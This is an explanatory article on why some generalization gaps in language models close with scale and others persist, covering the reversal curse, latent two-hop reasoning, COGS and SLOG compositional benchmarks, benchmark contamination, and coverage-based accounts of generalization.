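# Why some generalization gaps close with scale and others persist: the competing explanations

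## What is a generalization gap, and what could make it close or persist?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, or weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Generalization is how well the network performs on inputs outside that set. Networks usually do well on new inputs that resemble the training data and worse on inputs that differ from it systematically, such as sentences that arrange familiar words in ways not found in the training data. The generalization gap is the difference in accuracy between these two kinds of input. Some gaps have shrunk as language models have grown, others have hardly changed, and researchers disagree about why.

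### The two sides of the gap

Let P be the distribution of inputs behind the training data, and Q a distribution that differs from P in a stated way. For a trained model f, the gap is

gap(f) = accuracy of f on P − accuracy of f on Q

where both accuracies come from examples outside the training set. Accuracy on P is in-distribution accuracy; accuracy on Q is out-of-distribution accuracy. Statistics textbooks use "generalization gap" more narrowly, for the difference between performance on the training examples and performance on fresh examples from the same P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, separates the two: a shift from P to Q adds a further term on top of the textbook gap, and that term can be small only if some relation ties P to Q. The further term is the subject here.

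The experimenter chooses what counts as out of distribution. For decades the standard test was to shuffle a dataset and split it in two, so that both parts follow P. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) instead describes generalization tests that start from a "data property of interest" and a rule that sorts examples into training and test sets by that property. The property could be sentence length, a document's date, or the presence of a particular pair of words. A long sentence about cats is out of distribution if the rule reserves long sentences for testing, but in distribution if it reserves sentences about dogs instead. In most such tests, the right answer to a given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes (statisticians call this covariate shift), so a model that had fully learned the task would lose no accuracy.

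Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. To test it, *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) proposes splitting the data so that the parts are distributed as similarly as possible across training and test, and the combinations as differently as possible. A model's failure on the test set then can't be attributed to unfamiliar parts.

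The same test item can also be new to one model and familiar to another. COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as grammatical objects in its training set, then tests them as subjects. This structure is new to a small model trained only on COGS. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) point out in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that a language model with broad pretraining has already seen such subjects elsewhere, so its success on COGS is less impressive.

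The label "OOD" can mean different things in different papers. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses it for facts that the model saw individually but never as part of a combination. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses it for test items with at least one component that the model never saw. Chang and colleagues drew their components from random tables, so no learner could work out a missing entry, and accuracy should be at chance. Wang and colleagues' model had every fact it needed, so its zero accuracy is a real failure.

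### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the list at each position separately.

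A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one output token. Training consists mostly of next-token prediction. The model reads some text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, then the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Most models read left to right, so the sentence "A is B" trains them to produce B after A, but not A after B.

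Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and each layer runs only once. Serial depth, the number of computation steps that must follow one another within the pass, therefore depends on the number of layers. Extra width lets a layer do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add serial steps. A model can get more serial steps by writing intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, because each written token goes back in as input and starts a new pass from the bottom layer.

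A model can answer using facts stored in its weights during training, called parametric knowledge, or facts in the prompt, which attention can read directly. Several generalization gaps look very different depending on which source the model uses.

### A reversed fact and a two-hop question

Suppose a training set contains the sentence "Orla Venn is the architect of the Tarsk lighthouse", always with the name first. After training, the model completes "Orla Venn is the architect of" correctly, but when asked who the architect of the Tarsk lighthouse is, it gives another name. This is the reversal curse, the failure to recall "B is A" after training only on "A is B". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it with invented facts like this one in every model size they tested, up to GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Models could easily reverse the same kind of statement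 when it appeared in the prompt.

A swap is a fair test only if the reversed query is a valid inverse of the original relation, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) requires. For example, "Orla Venn is an architect" does not justify answering "Orla Venn" when asked to name an architect, and a model that gave that answer would be overgeneralizing.

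For the two-hop question, suppose training contains two separate sentences: "Ivo Lantry's teacher is Petra Solm" and "Petra Solm comes from Quillmouth". The question is where Ivo Lantry's teacher comes from. Wang and colleagues write the pattern as

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

Here h is the head entity (Lantry), t is the tail (Quillmouth), r₁ and r₂ are the relations "teacher" and "home town", and b is the bridge entity, Petra Solm, whom the question never mentions. Answering without writing her name is latent two-hop reasoning. A failure counts as evidence about combining facts only if the model can answer both single questions in the direction used here, which means naming Petra Solm as Lantry's teacher and Quillmouth as Petra Solm's home town. A success may not show that the model combined facts, because if some training document says outright that Lantry's teacher comes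 from Quillmouth, the model needs only one lookup.

The contrast between facts stored in a model's weights and facts given in the prompt is less clear for two-hop questions than for reversals. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on very simple two-hop questions about birth years, with all the facts in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50% at best, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. The models had no instruction or reasoning training after pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about finished commercial products, but it does show that a model may fail to combine facts even when they are in the prompt.

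### What "scale" bundles together

When people say that a gap closes "with scale", they may mean with more parameters, more layers, greater width, more training text, more varied training text, or more training compute. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of width, and its training compute grows roughly with parameters times training tokens. Model builders also tend to increase depth and width together, and people who collect more text usually collect more kinds of text, though neither is necessary.

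Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, while the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Both were trained on the same mix of text, so a difference in their performance cannot come from a richer corpus, but it could come from depth, width, total capacity or compute.

The effects of the amount and variety of text can also be separated. When Moisio and colleagues enlarged the COGS training set by 60% only by swapping words within existing sentence patterns, accuracy on the held-out structure barely changed, going from 2.1% to 1.7%. A training set of the same size that added new kinds of noun phrase, but never put the tested kind in subject position, raised accuracy to 92.4%. Someone who saw only the larger token count and the higher score would have wrongly attributed the gain to the amount of text.

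Successive commercial models differ in several ways at once. The new model is typically larger, trained on more and different text with more compute, and trained differently after pretraining. It may also write a chain of thought where its predecessor answered directly. Suppose the gap on two-hop questions falls from 60 points to 20 between one release and the next. The drop could have occurred because more web pages now state the combined facts outright, because the model has learned to chain facts in general, or because it has enough extra layers to finish the second lookup.

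Outsiders often cannot check whether a test differs from a model's training data. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) say that the cause of two-hop failures in proprietary models cannot be diagnosed, because the companies do not disclose their pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalization without checking that the test differs from the training data, often because the researchers have no access to that data. In those studies, it is unclear whether the test was out of distribution at all.

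The useful evidence comes from models that researchers train themselves, changing one ingredient and keeping the rest the same. Within each model size, Allen-Zhu compared architectures using the same training tokens, token order, random seed, depth and width. A single run at 8 billion parameters cost roughly $100,000. Most controlled experiments on generalization gaps use far smaller models and synthetic data, which gives researchers more control but leaves some doubt about whether the results carry over to larger models and natural data.

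### Three accounts

On the coverage account, a gap closes because growing training data comes to contain the test cases or close equivalents. *Contextures* (2025) takes a strong version of this view, holding that a pretraining set is so large that it is very likely to contain any given test sample, and that distribution shift then only changes the proportions of familiar things. Chang and colleagues define coverage through substitution. If two fragments of input have led to the same result in shared contexts, a model can swap one for the other and handle inputs it never saw. On this account, generalization depends on training coverage, meaning which parts and combinations the data contains and how often. A larger model trained on the same text would have room to store rarer combinations, but would generalize no further beyond what that text covers. In Chang and colleagues' two-hop task, data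 requirements grew with the number of distinct tokens at a rate that stayed stable from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

According to the algorithm account, larger models learn procedures that work beyond the training examples. The best argument for it is that such procedures can need far less capacity than memorization. If tasks combine K components out of M possible modules, the number of tasks grows like M to the power K, and a network that memorizes them needs capacity to match. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, prove that for a broad class of such tasks, a general solution exists whose neuron count grows only linearly in M. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about two-hop facts: a memorizing network stores every single fact and every combined fact, while a network that chains lookups stores each single fact at most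 twice. If the account is right, a larger model should gain accuracy on combinations unlike anything in its data, even with the data held fixed. Redhardt and colleagues did find that size helped on held-out tasks when training data was sufficient, but their theorem doesn't show that training will find the general solution.

On the limit account, a gap persists because one-directional storage or fixed depth limits what a model of any size can do. One-directional storage would explain failures on reversed facts. *DiffER* (2026) describes feed-forward networks as key-value memories that work in only one direction, so a model can retrieve the lighthouse from "Orla Venn" but not the name from the lighthouse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for reverse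 recall at zero. Fixed depth would explain failures on two-hop questions. If a model retrieves Petra Solm in its middle layers but stores her home town only in lower layers, it can't use that fact because the forward pass has already left those layers. This is called depth-local storage. A larger model would learn more facts and become more accurate in distribution, but its gap could widen because its out-of-distribution accuracy wouldn't improve. More layers would allow more steps, but always a finite number. The limit applies to a given architecture and training method, and changing either may remove it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models do recall reversed facts when training explicitly makes them predict the first-named entity, though they appear to store the two directions as separate entries.

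Different gaps may have different explanations. Coverage might explain COGS, while one-directional storage explains the reversal curse. All three explanations can also apply to a single gap, as Wang and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly. Their model learned a procedure for combining facts it had never seen together, looking up one in its lower layers and the other in its upper layers. It failed on facts that had appeared only singly in training, because the upper layers held no copy of them. Training text that used those facts as second hops should have put copies there. An architecture that let layers share their memory might have made the copies unnecessary. Karmim and colleagues found a similar failure with invented biographies. Their models, which ranged from 124 million to 774 million parameters, recalled single facts about people with over 90% accuracy, but answered only about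 1% of two-hop questions correctly when training had never shown those people in a combined fact. They attribute the failure to missing exposure rather than limited capacity. Depth-local storage would explain the results equally well, and testing larger models of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

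## Which gaps have narrowed as models grew, and which remain?

Apart from the reversal curse, two gaps have been measured for long enough to show a trend. Newer models answer more two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step, but the progress is uneven and hard to attribute to size. On the COGS benchmark, the gap for new words in known structures closed within a few years, while models still have difficulty with new structures on broader tests.

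### Two-hop questions from memory

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023) introduced the usual measure of two-hop failure. When a model answers both single-fact questions correctly, the compositionality gap is how often it still gets the combined question wrong. This is a generalization gap with accuracy on the single-fact questions fixed at 100%. In the GPT-3 family, larger models improved faster on single facts than on combined questions, so the gap did not shrink.

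Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models to see which of the two lookups was failing. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. To test the first lookup, the researchers checked whether the original song title made Stevie Wonder's name more probable in an intermediate layer than a different title did. To test the second, they adjusted that layer to strengthen the name and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder directly. A model would pass either test 50% of the time by chance.

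At the best layer, the first-hop test succeeded on 71% of prompts at 7 billion parameters, 72% at 13 billion and 78% at 70 billion, while the second-hop test succeeded on 64%, 65% and 61%. Larger models got better at identifying whom the question was about, but not at using the result. These rates measure internal effects, not correct answers, and each comes from a single layer, so they could understate the second-hop ability of a model that spreads the second lookup over several layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises later work with a similar finding, that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity the model has correctly retrieved.

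Correct answers can also come from a shortcut, a learned association between the first entity and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that for 85% of Press and colleagues' questions, the person and the answer appeared together in Dolma, a public training corpus. Their test, SOCRATES, excludes any question whose first entity and answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also discarded correct answers that a model could give with the first entity blanked out, and answers where it wrote down the intermediate step. On the remaining questions whose individual facts GPT-4o knew, it scored 92.8% with a chain of thought and 7.6% without.

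The 7.6% mostly reflects questions about years, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge entity. One such question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born. GPT-4o answered 5.7% of the year questions correctly, but 84.5% of those with a country as the bridge, such as the national anthem of the country where a university stands. There are few country questions, but the difference is too large to ignore. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining text presents country facts together, or in combination, more often. That would fit the coverage account, but the benefit would have to come from general exposure to such combinations, since no document in their collection linked the particular entities tested.

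Size made only a modest difference within model families. GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points on the questions where both could be compared, and Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Accuracy with a chain of thought rose much more steeply with size. Still, some latent composition is genuine even in a small model. The researchers searched every training sequence for OLMo 7B and confirmed that the first entity and the answer never appeared together. Of 110 questions whose single facts the model learned, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training, and for 12 of those it had learned the single facts first.

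### Newer models, different questions

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported much higher scores for models that had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Adding a third fact reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by less than half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters.

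*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron in October 2026 with reasoning switched off. The models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly when they knew every fact involved, and at most 12% of questions that needed four or more facts.

The scores of 7.6% in 2024 and 60% in 2026 can't be read as an eightfold improvement, because they come from different sets of questions. SOCRATES consists almost entirely of year questions, on which GPT-4o was very weak. Detkov and colleagues sampled random chains through 30 Wikidata relations, including director, founder and birth year, and Greenblatt built a separate set of questions. As the country and year scores show, a change in the mix of questions alone could change the average substantially.

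The safeguards against shortcuts also differ. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which two non-adjacent entities had a direct link in Wikidata. This filter is weaker than searching billions of documents, since two entities can appear together on many web pages without a Wikidata link. The safeguards affect scores. Models scored about three times higher on a second test that Yang and colleagues built with almost the same mix of question types as SOCRATES but none of its safeguards. Greenblatt also tried adding meaningless text, called filler tokens, after the question, which helped the strongest models.

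Comparisons within a single test are safer. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Opus 4 on Greenblatt's questions is a real difference between the two models, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from size. No comparable results for closed models newer than Gemini 3 Pro seem to have appeared by October 2026.

### Two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt

Detkov and colleagues ran a second version of their test with all the facts in the prompt. They gave every entity an invented name, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. Accuracy fell on longer chains, with Kimi dropping to 81% at four hops and 29% at six. These models evidently have enough layers to chain two facts when both are in the prompt. A simple shortage of serial depth would explain their failures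 when answering from memory only if retrieving a fact from the weights uses more layers than reading it from the prompt.

Two-hop tasks vary widely in difficulty, even when the prompt contains all the necessary information. When the prompt listed the connections of a random graph, the same models could name a direct neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Finding a node exactly two steps away is harder than following one chain, because the model must also rule out nodes it could reach in a single step. Twelve other models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

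Allen-Zhu's pretraining runs suggest that ordinary web text may teach little of this skill. The results were public by December 2025, so they are no newer than the released models above. In the version without background text, the whole problem was seven sentences long. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored 50%, but every other model stayed within five points of the guessing rate, including several that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. All the models could recall a birth year from a list of five people at least 99% of the time, so what they struggled with was following the link from one person to another. Changing the attributes, question wording or answer format did not change the result.

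Training data probably accounts for part of this. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters and small extra connections between neighbouring tokens reached near-perfect accuracy on a synthetic multi-hop retrieval task when its training data included examples of the task. Besides differing in size from Allen-Zhu's models, the released models that scored 100% for Detkov and colleagues had further training after pretraining and were tested on different questions. No experiment has varied these factors separately to explain the difference between 50% and 100%.

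### COGS: new words and new structures

One gap in *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) did close. The test set has 21 kinds of sentence, with a thousand examples of each. Eighteen kinds use a familiar word in a familiar structure, but in a position where the word never appeared in training. "Hedgehog", for example, is only a subject in training and becomes an object in the test. The other three kinds use new structures. One puts phrases like "the cake on the plate" in subject position, and the other two nest prepositional phrases or that-clauses more deeply than any training sentence. A small transformer trained from scratch scored 96% on familiar kinds of sentence and 35% on the generalization set. It got almost none of the sentences with new structures right.

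Kim and Linzen then varied model size and training data separately. At this small scale, at least, using five times as many parameters did not raise average accuracy and, if anything, lowered it. Giving the transformer a hundred training examples for each held-back word, instead of one, raised its overall score to 63%, but it improved only on new words in known structures.

Since 18 of the 21 kinds test only new words, a model can score almost 86% overall without translating any new structure correctly. Progress slowed near that level. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) found in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* that the best general-purpose sequence models still scored below 88% overall and close to zero on new structures. One of them, BART, had broad pretraining and scored 77.5% overall. Parsers that explicitly build a sentence's meaning from its parts could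 exceed 98%.

Later that year, *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reported 99.2% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which implies at least 94% on new structures. The prompts first broke each sentence into parts, then had the model translate increasingly complex pieces one after another into a simpler output notation without variables. Such accuracy did not require a large model. T5-base, a much smaller pretrained model, reached 89.8% in the same notation, and 99.5% with extra training examples from a learned grammar.

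Generalizing to new words does not require a large model. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, with only three encoder and three decoder layers, scored above 99% on new words. Lake and Baroni had trained it on many small tasks that each required recombining parts, but it still scored 0% on new structures.

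Larger models did better on CFQ, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, but changing the output format helped far more. On the splits with new combinations of familiar parts, average accuracy rose from 34.6% for T5-base to 40.9% for T5-large and 49.5% for the 3-billion-parameter T5. Having T5-large produce an intermediate form of the query, rather than the query itself, raised its accuracy to 80.2%.

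The near-perfect COGS scores did not carry over to a wider range of structures. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes SLOG, which adds 17 kinds of structural generalization, as the current standard test. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists scores of 27.1% for a transformer trained from scratch, 40.6% for T5 and 40.1% for LLaMA. A parser with hand-written rules for combining meanings scored 70.8%. LLaMA scored 98.9% on prepositional phrases nested three deep, but only 20.6% at depths of five to twelve. The T5 and LLaMA figures come from the original 2023 SLOG paper, so they are weak evidence of how current large models would do.

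Wei's system scored 67.3% with only 81,000 trained parameters on top of a frozen language model, although it also learned from grammatical labels. Its partial scores were misleading in the same way as GPT-4o's average on SOCRATES. It scored 41.4% on one category, but Wei's breakdown by grammatical pattern showed that it got every sentence right in six patterns and every sentence wrong in four. The failures all involved verb patterns absent from the training data.

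| Gap | Earliest figure | Latest figure | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions from memory | 7.6% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 60% (Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026); 37–64% (three open models, October 2026) | Question mix, shortcut filters, developers, training data |
| Two-hop questions with facts in the prompt | About 50%, with guessing at 33.3% (8-billion-parameter transformers, 2025) | 100% (three open models, October 2026) | Model size, training after pretraining, form of the task |
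| COGS, new words in known structures | About 41%, inferred from the 35% overall score (2020) | Above 99% (2023) | Training on many small recombination tasks |
| COGS, new structures | Near 0% (2020) | At least 94%, inferred from the 99.2% overall score (2022) | Pretraining, output notation, step-by-step prompting |
| SLOG, wider range of new structures | 40.6% (T5, 2023) | 67.3% (Wei, 2026); 70.8% for the older rule-based parser | Grammatical labels, architecture; no newer large model in the comparison |

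## Does broader training data make the test familiar?

The coverage account has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the training data contains the test items or paraphrases of them, so a model can score well from memory. In the weak version, the data contains only parts of the test items, but in enough contexts for a model to learn which parts are interchangeable. Only the weak version predicts that a model will get an item right when the data contains neither the item nor a paraphrase of it.

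### Test items in other words

Developers usually look for test items in their training data by matching strings of words or characters, which misses reworded problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded problems in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second.

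The researchers searched for duplicates of test items in all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They ranked training items by similarity to each test item using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. A language model then judged whether 100 close matches per test item in each dataset were duplicates. On 190 pairs that the researchers also labelled by hand, it wrongly classified at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates.

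The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. None of the standard filters the researchers tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories, accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 66% to 86–88%, the same level as on the duplicated half. Verbatim copies raised accuracy no more than reworded ones. When the researchers instead trained the model on items that ranked as very similar to MuSR questions but were not duplicates, accuracy stayed at 65–69%, so similarity of topic alone did not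 help.

The other benchmarks gave weaker results. Duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half of MBPP from 46.4% to 53.6%, compared with 48.8% for similar non-duplicates, but each figure has a standard error of more than three points. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates did not help with unseen items, and similar non-duplicates lowered accuracy from 37% to 23%. About half of ZebraLogic's test set already appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training data, which makes those results hard to interpret.

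The MuSR result doesn't fit the strong version well. The model gained as much on questions without duplicates as on questions with them, so it must have learned something about MuSR questions in general. The researchers call such gains shallow when they don't extend to related benchmarks, and the model's score on TrueDetective, another test built on detective stories, did not change. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on that test, where guessing gives about 24%, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement. The duplicates also came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and solutions from a better teacher model increased the gains. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to work through this kind of question. On MBPP, the gains did extend to a related benchmark, HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

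The researchers estimated that real training data contains about four duplicates of a given MBPP item per 10,000 examples. When they trained three models on MuSR duplicates at that rate, accuracy on questions without duplicates was 10–11 points higher than after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The experiment also used more MuSR duplicates than the search had found in real data. Four duplicates each of 125 questions made up 5% of the training examples, whereas the search had found no natural MuSR duplicates. Contamination could plausibly account for a ten-point difference between two models, but nobody has shown how much of the progress between model generations it explains.

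### Familiar words in new roles

Pretraining undermines COGS's test of new words in a similar way, since web text almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as a grammatical object. When Kim, Linzen and Smolensky replaced such words with nonsense strings like "bahufowu" that never occur in T5's pretraining data, T5-base's overall score fell from 83% to 64–69%. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and also found that scores fell sharply for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining.

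Kim, Linzen and Smolensky also tested the nonsense words in the roles in which T5 had seen them during training on COGS. T5 scored 70–78% there and 74–80% on new roles, so it seems to have had trouble with nonsense words in any role. The drop therefore does not show that T5 had been relying on memories of "hedgehog" as an object. A gap between familiar and new roles did appear when the researchers gave each word a new vocabulary entry instead of spelling it out. T5-base then scored 38–79% on familiar roles and only 7–37% on new ones, depending on how they initialised the entries. A model that had learned a general rule for subjects and objects would not be so sensitive to how the word was represented.

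### Coverage by substitution

Chang and colleagues give the weak version a precise form. In their two-hop task, each input has three tokens and the answer is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The first step turns x₁ and x₂ into a hidden value, and the second combines that value with x₃. In the earlier example, x₁ is Ivo Lantry, x₂ is "teacher", x₃ is "home town", and the hidden value is Petra Solm. The training examples contain whole inputs and final answers, but never the hidden value.

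Three definitions determine what a learner can work out from such data by substitution:

- Two fragments of input are *functionally k-equivalent* if the training data shows them in at least k shared contexts and they lead to the same answer in every context they share.
- The *substitution graph* has a point for every possible input. A line joins two inputs if one becomes the other when a fragment is swapped for an equivalent one.
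- The *k-coverage* of a training set consists of every input that a chain of such swaps connects to a training example.

Suppose the training set has four examples:

| Fragment (x₁, x₂) | Context (x₃) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ivo Lantry, teacher | home town | Quillmouth |
| Tarsk school, founder | home town | Quillmouth |
| Ivo Lantry, teacher | birth year | 1931 |
| Orla Venn, aunt | profession | botanist |

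All three fragments refer to Petra Solm, but the learner doesn't know this. When k = 1, Lantry's teacher and the school's founder are equivalent because they share one context, "home town", and lead to the same answer there. The training set also gives the birth year of Lantry's teacher. Replacing the teacher with the founder in that example produces the unseen input "Tarsk school, founder, birth year", so that input is covered and the learner can answer 1931.

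The input "Orla Venn, aunt, birth year" has the same correct answer but is not covered, because Orla Venn's aunt shares no context with anyone else in the data. Many studies would call it in-distribution, since both steps it needs occur somewhere in training. Adding one example that gives the aunt's home town as Quillmouth would cover it.

The example also shows why k matters. Many people come from Quillmouth, so a single matching answer is poor evidence that two descriptions refer to the same person. Raising k to 2 leaves the question about the founder's birth year uncovered until the data contains a second context in which the two fragments agree.

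### How much data coverage takes

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on tasks like this one, with random tables for both steps. With 50 different tokens, a training set of 5,000 examples covered every in-distribution test item at k = 1, but the models needed about 20,000 examples to answer them all within the allotted training. Accuracy rose abruptly at around that size.

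The amount of evidence for each item explains much of the delay. In a run with 10,000 examples, the model learned items that remained covered at high k much sooner than items with only one or two supporting contexts, some of which still lagged after 50,000 passes through the data. Fragments with the same hidden value developed similar representations inside the model, especially where the data gave more evidence. Accuracy outside coverage stayed at the chance level of 2% however long training lasted, which is the best possible result with random tables.

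The researchers also proved how much data a learner needs if it generalizes within k-coverage. For n tokens, the training set must grow roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from asking when swaps connect all the fragments that share a hidden value. There are n³ possible inputs, so with N training examples, the chance that a given input appears in training is about p = N/n³. Each hidden value has about n fragments. Two of them share np² contexts on average, and when that number is small, the probability that they share at least k is roughly (np²)ᵏ. A random graph with n points becomes connected once the probability of a line between two points reaches about 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

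(np²)ᵏ ≈ 1/n, so p ≈ n^(−1/2 − 1/(2k)), and N = n³p ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. For k of 2 or more, the researchers also proved that such a learner fails on some two-hop tasks if the training set is smaller.

The standard model, with 96 million parameters, had a measured exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required almost five times as many examples. The exponent barely changed with model size. It was 2.13 at 68 million parameters and 2.28 at 1.5 billion.

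The agreement with theory is encouraging but loose. Any exponent between 2 and 2.5 would fit some value of k, the amount of required evidence, and the researchers did not measure k independently. They also tested only 50 to 200 tokens and located each threshold to within about a third. An error of that size at one end of the range could move the exponent by roughly 0.2. On a related task with two parallel first steps, the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17 between the smallest and largest models, a drop that is hard to distinguish from measurement error. Even if the exponent is stable, a larger model might still need fewer examples by some constant factor.

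Training models to write out each hidden intermediate answer reduced the data requirement considerably, lowering the exponent on a three-hop task from 2.58 to 1.76. With this training, tasks with two, three and five hops had nearly the same exponent, as one would expect if a chain of thought turns a long problem into a series of single lookups.

### When one variable acts through two paths

Substitution works in the two-hop task because the second step depends on the first two tokens only through the hidden value. Chang and colleagues also built a task in which x₂ feeds into both steps. Suppose the second step is to find when Petra Solm first took up the role mentioned in the question. The answer depends on both the person and the role, teacher or founder. "Ivo Lantry's teacher" and "the Tarsk school's founder" still refer to the same person, but the learner can no longer swap one for the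 other. It can only swap fragments with the same hidden value and the same x₂.

The researchers call this path ambiguity. With it, a training set of the same size covers fewer test items, and the models did much worse. On the ordinary two-hop task with 50 tokens, 20,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. With two paths, the model still fell short of that after 50,000 examples, even though there are only about 61,000 possible in-distribution inputs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running memory, also failed. Training on intermediate answers helped but did not raise accuracy to the two-hop level.

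One model did reach 96% after 36,000 passes through the data. It kept a separate representation of each hidden value for each value of x₂, rather than a single shared one. Path ambiguity therefore makes learning very slow, but high accuracy is still possible. The result also shows that a model can eventually answer nearly all the test items without learning the two-step structure a person would use to describe the task.

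### When is a combination unseen?

So far, a combination has counted as new if its exact sequence of parts was missing from training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue that this criterion is too weak. They trained models to apply sequences of simple functions, or modules, to six-letter strings, and tested them on new sequences. Two different sequences can compute the same function, which they call composition equivalence.

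If one module keeps only the vowels in a string and another returns the most frequent letter, applying both to "banana" gives "a" in either order. For "pepper", keeping the vowels first gives "e", but finding the most frequent letter first gives "p", which the vowel module then removes. A model trained on one order would therefore get strings like "banana" right in the other order without having learned to combine the modules.

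Pruthi and colleagues compared these string functions with six random lookup tables, no two sequences of which computed the same function. Models trained only on final outputs scored zero on new sequences of lookup tables, even sequences of two. When the researchers padded the sequences with a module that does nothing, the same kind of model scored nearly perfectly, because many "new" sequences now differed from training sequences only in the position of the padding. Models trained to write out each intermediate string did well with or without padding.

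On the string functions, the researchers varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 4% when none did and 70% when all did. These figures depend heavily on what counts as equivalent. The researchers treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output on as little as 1% of inputs. When they required agreement on 95% of inputs instead, accuracy was 84% even with no equivalents in training. The models therefore failed only when the split removed functions that overlapped slightly with the test functions as well as near-copies, and such a split may separate training and test in other ways too. The result with random lookup tables avoids this problem.

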